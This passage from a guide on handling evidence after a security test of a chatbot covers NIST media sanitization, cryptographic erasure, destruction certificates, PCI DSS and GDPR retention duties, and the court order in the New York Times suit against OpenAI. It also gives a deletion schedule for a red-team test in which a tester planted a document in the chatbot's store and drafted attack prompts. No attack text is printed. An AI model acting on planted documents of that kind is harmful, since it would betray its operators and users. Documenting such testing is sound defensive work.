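The usual reference for deletion is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Its second revision, published in September 2025, replaced the 2014 version. Sanitization means making data on a storage medium infeasible to recover for a given level of effort, so the right method depends on how hard someone might try to recover the data.

Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of the same guidelines, describe three levels. Clearing a device means overwriting all the storage that ordinary commands can reach, or resetting the device to its factory state. This stops somebody with ordinary software from recovering the data. Purging also stops a well-equipped laboratory from recovering it, and can leave the device usable. It usually relies on a special command built into the drive. Destroying makes the device useless, for example by melting or burning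 it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that these techniques may not work.

Putting a file in the recycle bin does not even clear it, because its contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. Overwriting is also unreliable on the solid-state drives in most laptops, which spread data over many memory cells and keep spare ones that the user cannot address. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage but makes only 900 available, so the user cannot reach about 12 per cent of it. Some people used to overwrite drives as many as 39 times. The draft advises against this and recommends purging or destroying the drive instead.

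Deleting a single file reliably is therefore difficult, and Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing the whole device, which a tester can't do on day four of a ten-day test. But if the tester encrypts the file from the start, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, usually in a fraction of a second. This method, called cryptographic erasure, may also be the only workable one for cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical drives.

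Cryptographic erasure fails if:

- the data was on the drive before the encryption began
- a copy of the key survives in a backup, a password manager or a colleague's files
- the encryption is weak
- somebody has saved a decrypted copy elsewhere

If the testing tool saves a response in an ordinary folder and the tester then moves it to an encrypted one, the unencrypted original may survive in the drive's spare cells. The tool should therefore write to the encrypted folder from the start. Encryption software can also leave keys in files that other programs can read. For this reason, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining key erasure with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy of them.

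In the chatbot test, the best arrangement is to store conversation 48213 in a separate encrypted container with its own key. Destroying that key on day four makes the laptop and backup copies unreadable at the same time, provided the backup does not contain the key. The rest of the evidence has a different key, so it remains available for the report.

### What a certificate of destruction proves

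Somebody has to check that a device was properly sanitized, and Chandramouli and Hibbard divide this into two checks. Verification is checking whether the technique finished without errors, and validation is checking whether it was adequate for the data. Using a magnet to erase a solid-state drive could pass verification but would fail validation, because these drives do not store data magnetically and the magnet would remove nothing. Chandramouli and Hibbard do not consider it necessary to search a cleared or purged drive for leftover data unless the organisation explicitly requires it.

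The tester then completes a certificate listing the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was verified, and where the device will go next. The people who did the checks sign it and add their names, contact details, the date and the place. NIST makes it optional to record whether backups exist and where they are, but this should be compulsory for test data.

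A certificate is good evidence that somebody sanitized a particular device, but it can't show that no other copy exists. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that if an organisation didn't track its devices from the beginning, its certificates show only that some of them were sanitized. The owner should therefore compare the certificates with the inventory and ask about any entry with no recorded outcome. This comparison wouldn't reveal a copy that a dishonest tester had left out of both records.

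The form also suits physical drives better than cloud storage, because cloud providers rarely tell customers which drive held their data. For a cloud copy, the tester can record the file's identifier, the time of the deletion request, the provider's confirmation and, for cryptographic erasure, the key's identifier. For the logs of a hosted model, the tester may have only the provider's published terms to record.

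### Records that have to outlast the raw data

Some rules require people to keep test records. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle card payments to keep the results of penetration tests and repairs for at least 12 months. They must also test at least once every 12 months, so the previous year's results should still be available when the next test begins.

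The GDPR seems to conflict with keeping test data. A hired tester who handles personal data for the owner is usually a "processor", and Article 28 requires a contract that makes the tester delete or return all the personal data when the work ends, whichever the owner chooses, and delete existing copies. The exception is data that EU or national law requires the tester to keep. PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law, so a tester cannot use it as a reason to keep customers' conversations.

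The two rules rarely conflict in practice. PCI DSS requires the tested company to keep test results, while the GDPR requires the tester to return or delete personal data. A report can describe the leak, the repair and the retest without including customers' data. PCI DSS also allows hosting companies to give their customers redacted test results as evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that testers keep evidence "for a period of time", subject to local law, but says they should wipe card data from their systems at the end of the engagement.

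A conversation number such as 48213 can still be personal data in a redacted record, because the owner can use it to find the customer. The tester can use "conversation A" in their copy instead, and the owner can keep the note that connects the two.

Returning data makes sense only if the owner doesn't already have it. The owner has the original conversation but not the tester's logs, scripts and attack prompts. The tester should send these by secure transfer and delete its own copies only after the owner confirms that the files open. A sample clause from Law Insider, a library of contract terms, requires the processor to confirm deletion or return in writing, with the date. Article 28 also gives the owner a right to the information it needs to check compliance, including through audits.

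Another reason to keep some material is that a retest needs the exact requests and prompts, along with the model's version and settings, but no customer data. In one of the PCI council's example cases, the client repaired all serious and medium flaws within 90 days, so deleting the evidence after 30 days would have been too soon.

A dispute may arise later still, so the tester should also keep the logs of the test, without the text of any customer's conversation.

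Researchers also want others to be able to repeat their work, which is harder with hosted models because the provider can withdraw them at any time. OpenAI closed its interface for generating videos on 24 September 2026, so nobody can rerun an attack there. For a discontinued model, the recorded answers may be the only evidence left. Researchers can keep the prompts, the scores and a set of answers with personal details replaced, and explain in the paper what they deleted.

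### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override all of these plans. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The court reasoned that even short-lived data could matter to the case and that it was too early to judge whether keeping everything was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. A few days later, the court refused to reconsider. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, as Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*.

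OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered people with ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and developers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy promises, but complied while it appealed.

The parties then agreed to end the order's general duty to preserve data. According to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, Judge Ona Wang signed a new order on 9 October 2025 that ended this duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. On 22 October, OpenAI said it would continue to store limited user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

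A tester who used OpenAI's developer interface that summer without zero retention could have promised a client in good faith that the logs would be deleted within 30 days. The promise would have been wrong because the order required OpenAI to keep the logs, and the tester could not have prevented that. The order did not cover data that OpenAI had never stored, which is the best argument for keeping clients' data away from hosted models.

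A court can also order the tester or the owner to keep evidence, for example after customers sue over a leak. Deleting it then could be a serious offence. The contract can allow for this:

> If a law or court order requires either party to keep test data past its deletion date, that party tells the other within two working days, unless the law forbids doing so. The party keeps only the data it is required to keep, stores it separately and deletes it when the requirement ends.

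### The deletion schedule for the chatbot test

The parties can avoid most of the conflict between keeping and deleting data by treating the report, the redacted evidence and the raw data separately. The report contains no customer data, so the owner can keep it for years. The parties must keep the redacted evidence until the retests are over and enough time has passed for any early dispute to arise. They should delete the raw data as soon as the owner confirms that nobody needs it.

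Suppose the tester delivers the report on day 17 and the parties allow 90 days for the remaining retests. Suppose also that the tester planted one document on day six, where only test accounts could reach it, and used a hosted model to draft attack prompts throughout. The schedule might look like this:

| Item | Location | Keeper | Deletion date | Method | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 48213 | Encrypted container on the laptop | Tester | Day 4 | Destroy the key | Log entry with the time and the key's identifier |
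| Backup of that container | Testing firm's backup server | Firm's IT manager | Unreadable from day 4, gone by day 33 | Destroy the key, then let the backup expire | Backup settings, and a check that the backup contains no key |
| Planted document | Chatbot's document store | Owner | Day 10 | Delete the file and its index entries | A search for the code finds nothing |
| Drafts of attack prompts | Provider of the tester's AI tool | Provider | Day 40, or up to two years later if flagged | Automatic deletion | Provider's terms only |
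| Attacks sent through the chatbot | Developer of the rented model | Owner, through its account | 30 days after the last retest, or later if flagged | Automatic deletion | Developer's terms only |
| Messages and tickets about the test | Both companies' systems | A named person at each | Day 24 | Delete messages and attachments | A search for "Heron" finds nothing |
| Test accounts and their memories | Chatbot | Owner | Day 107 | Delete the accounts and everything stored for them | Owner's written confirmation |
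| Redacted evidence | Encrypted archive | Testing firm | Day 137 | Destroy the key | Certificate |
| Final report | Both companies' archives | Each company | Firm's copy after a year, owner's copy under its own policy | Destroy the key | Certificate for the firm's copy |
| Laptop drive | Testing firm | Firm's IT manager | When the laptop leaves the firm | Purge | Certificate with the serial number |

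Day 33 is based on the assumption that the firm keeps each backup for 30 days. Day 24 is a week after the report, so both companies have time to move anything useful out of their messages. The redacted evidence is kept for 30 days after the final retest in case the owner disputes the result.

If the log search on day three had found an earlier intruder, the tester would have had to keep all the records until the investigators released them.

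On day 137, the testing firm can send the owner a short statement with the certificates:

> We have destroyed all raw data and all redacted evidence from the Heron test. We keep one copy of the report, which contains no customer data. We know of no legal order that requires us to keep more. We used a hosted model to draft attack prompts on days 1 to 10. Its provider may keep flagged prompts for up to two years, and we cannot confirm whether it flagged any of ours. We did not send any customer data to the model.
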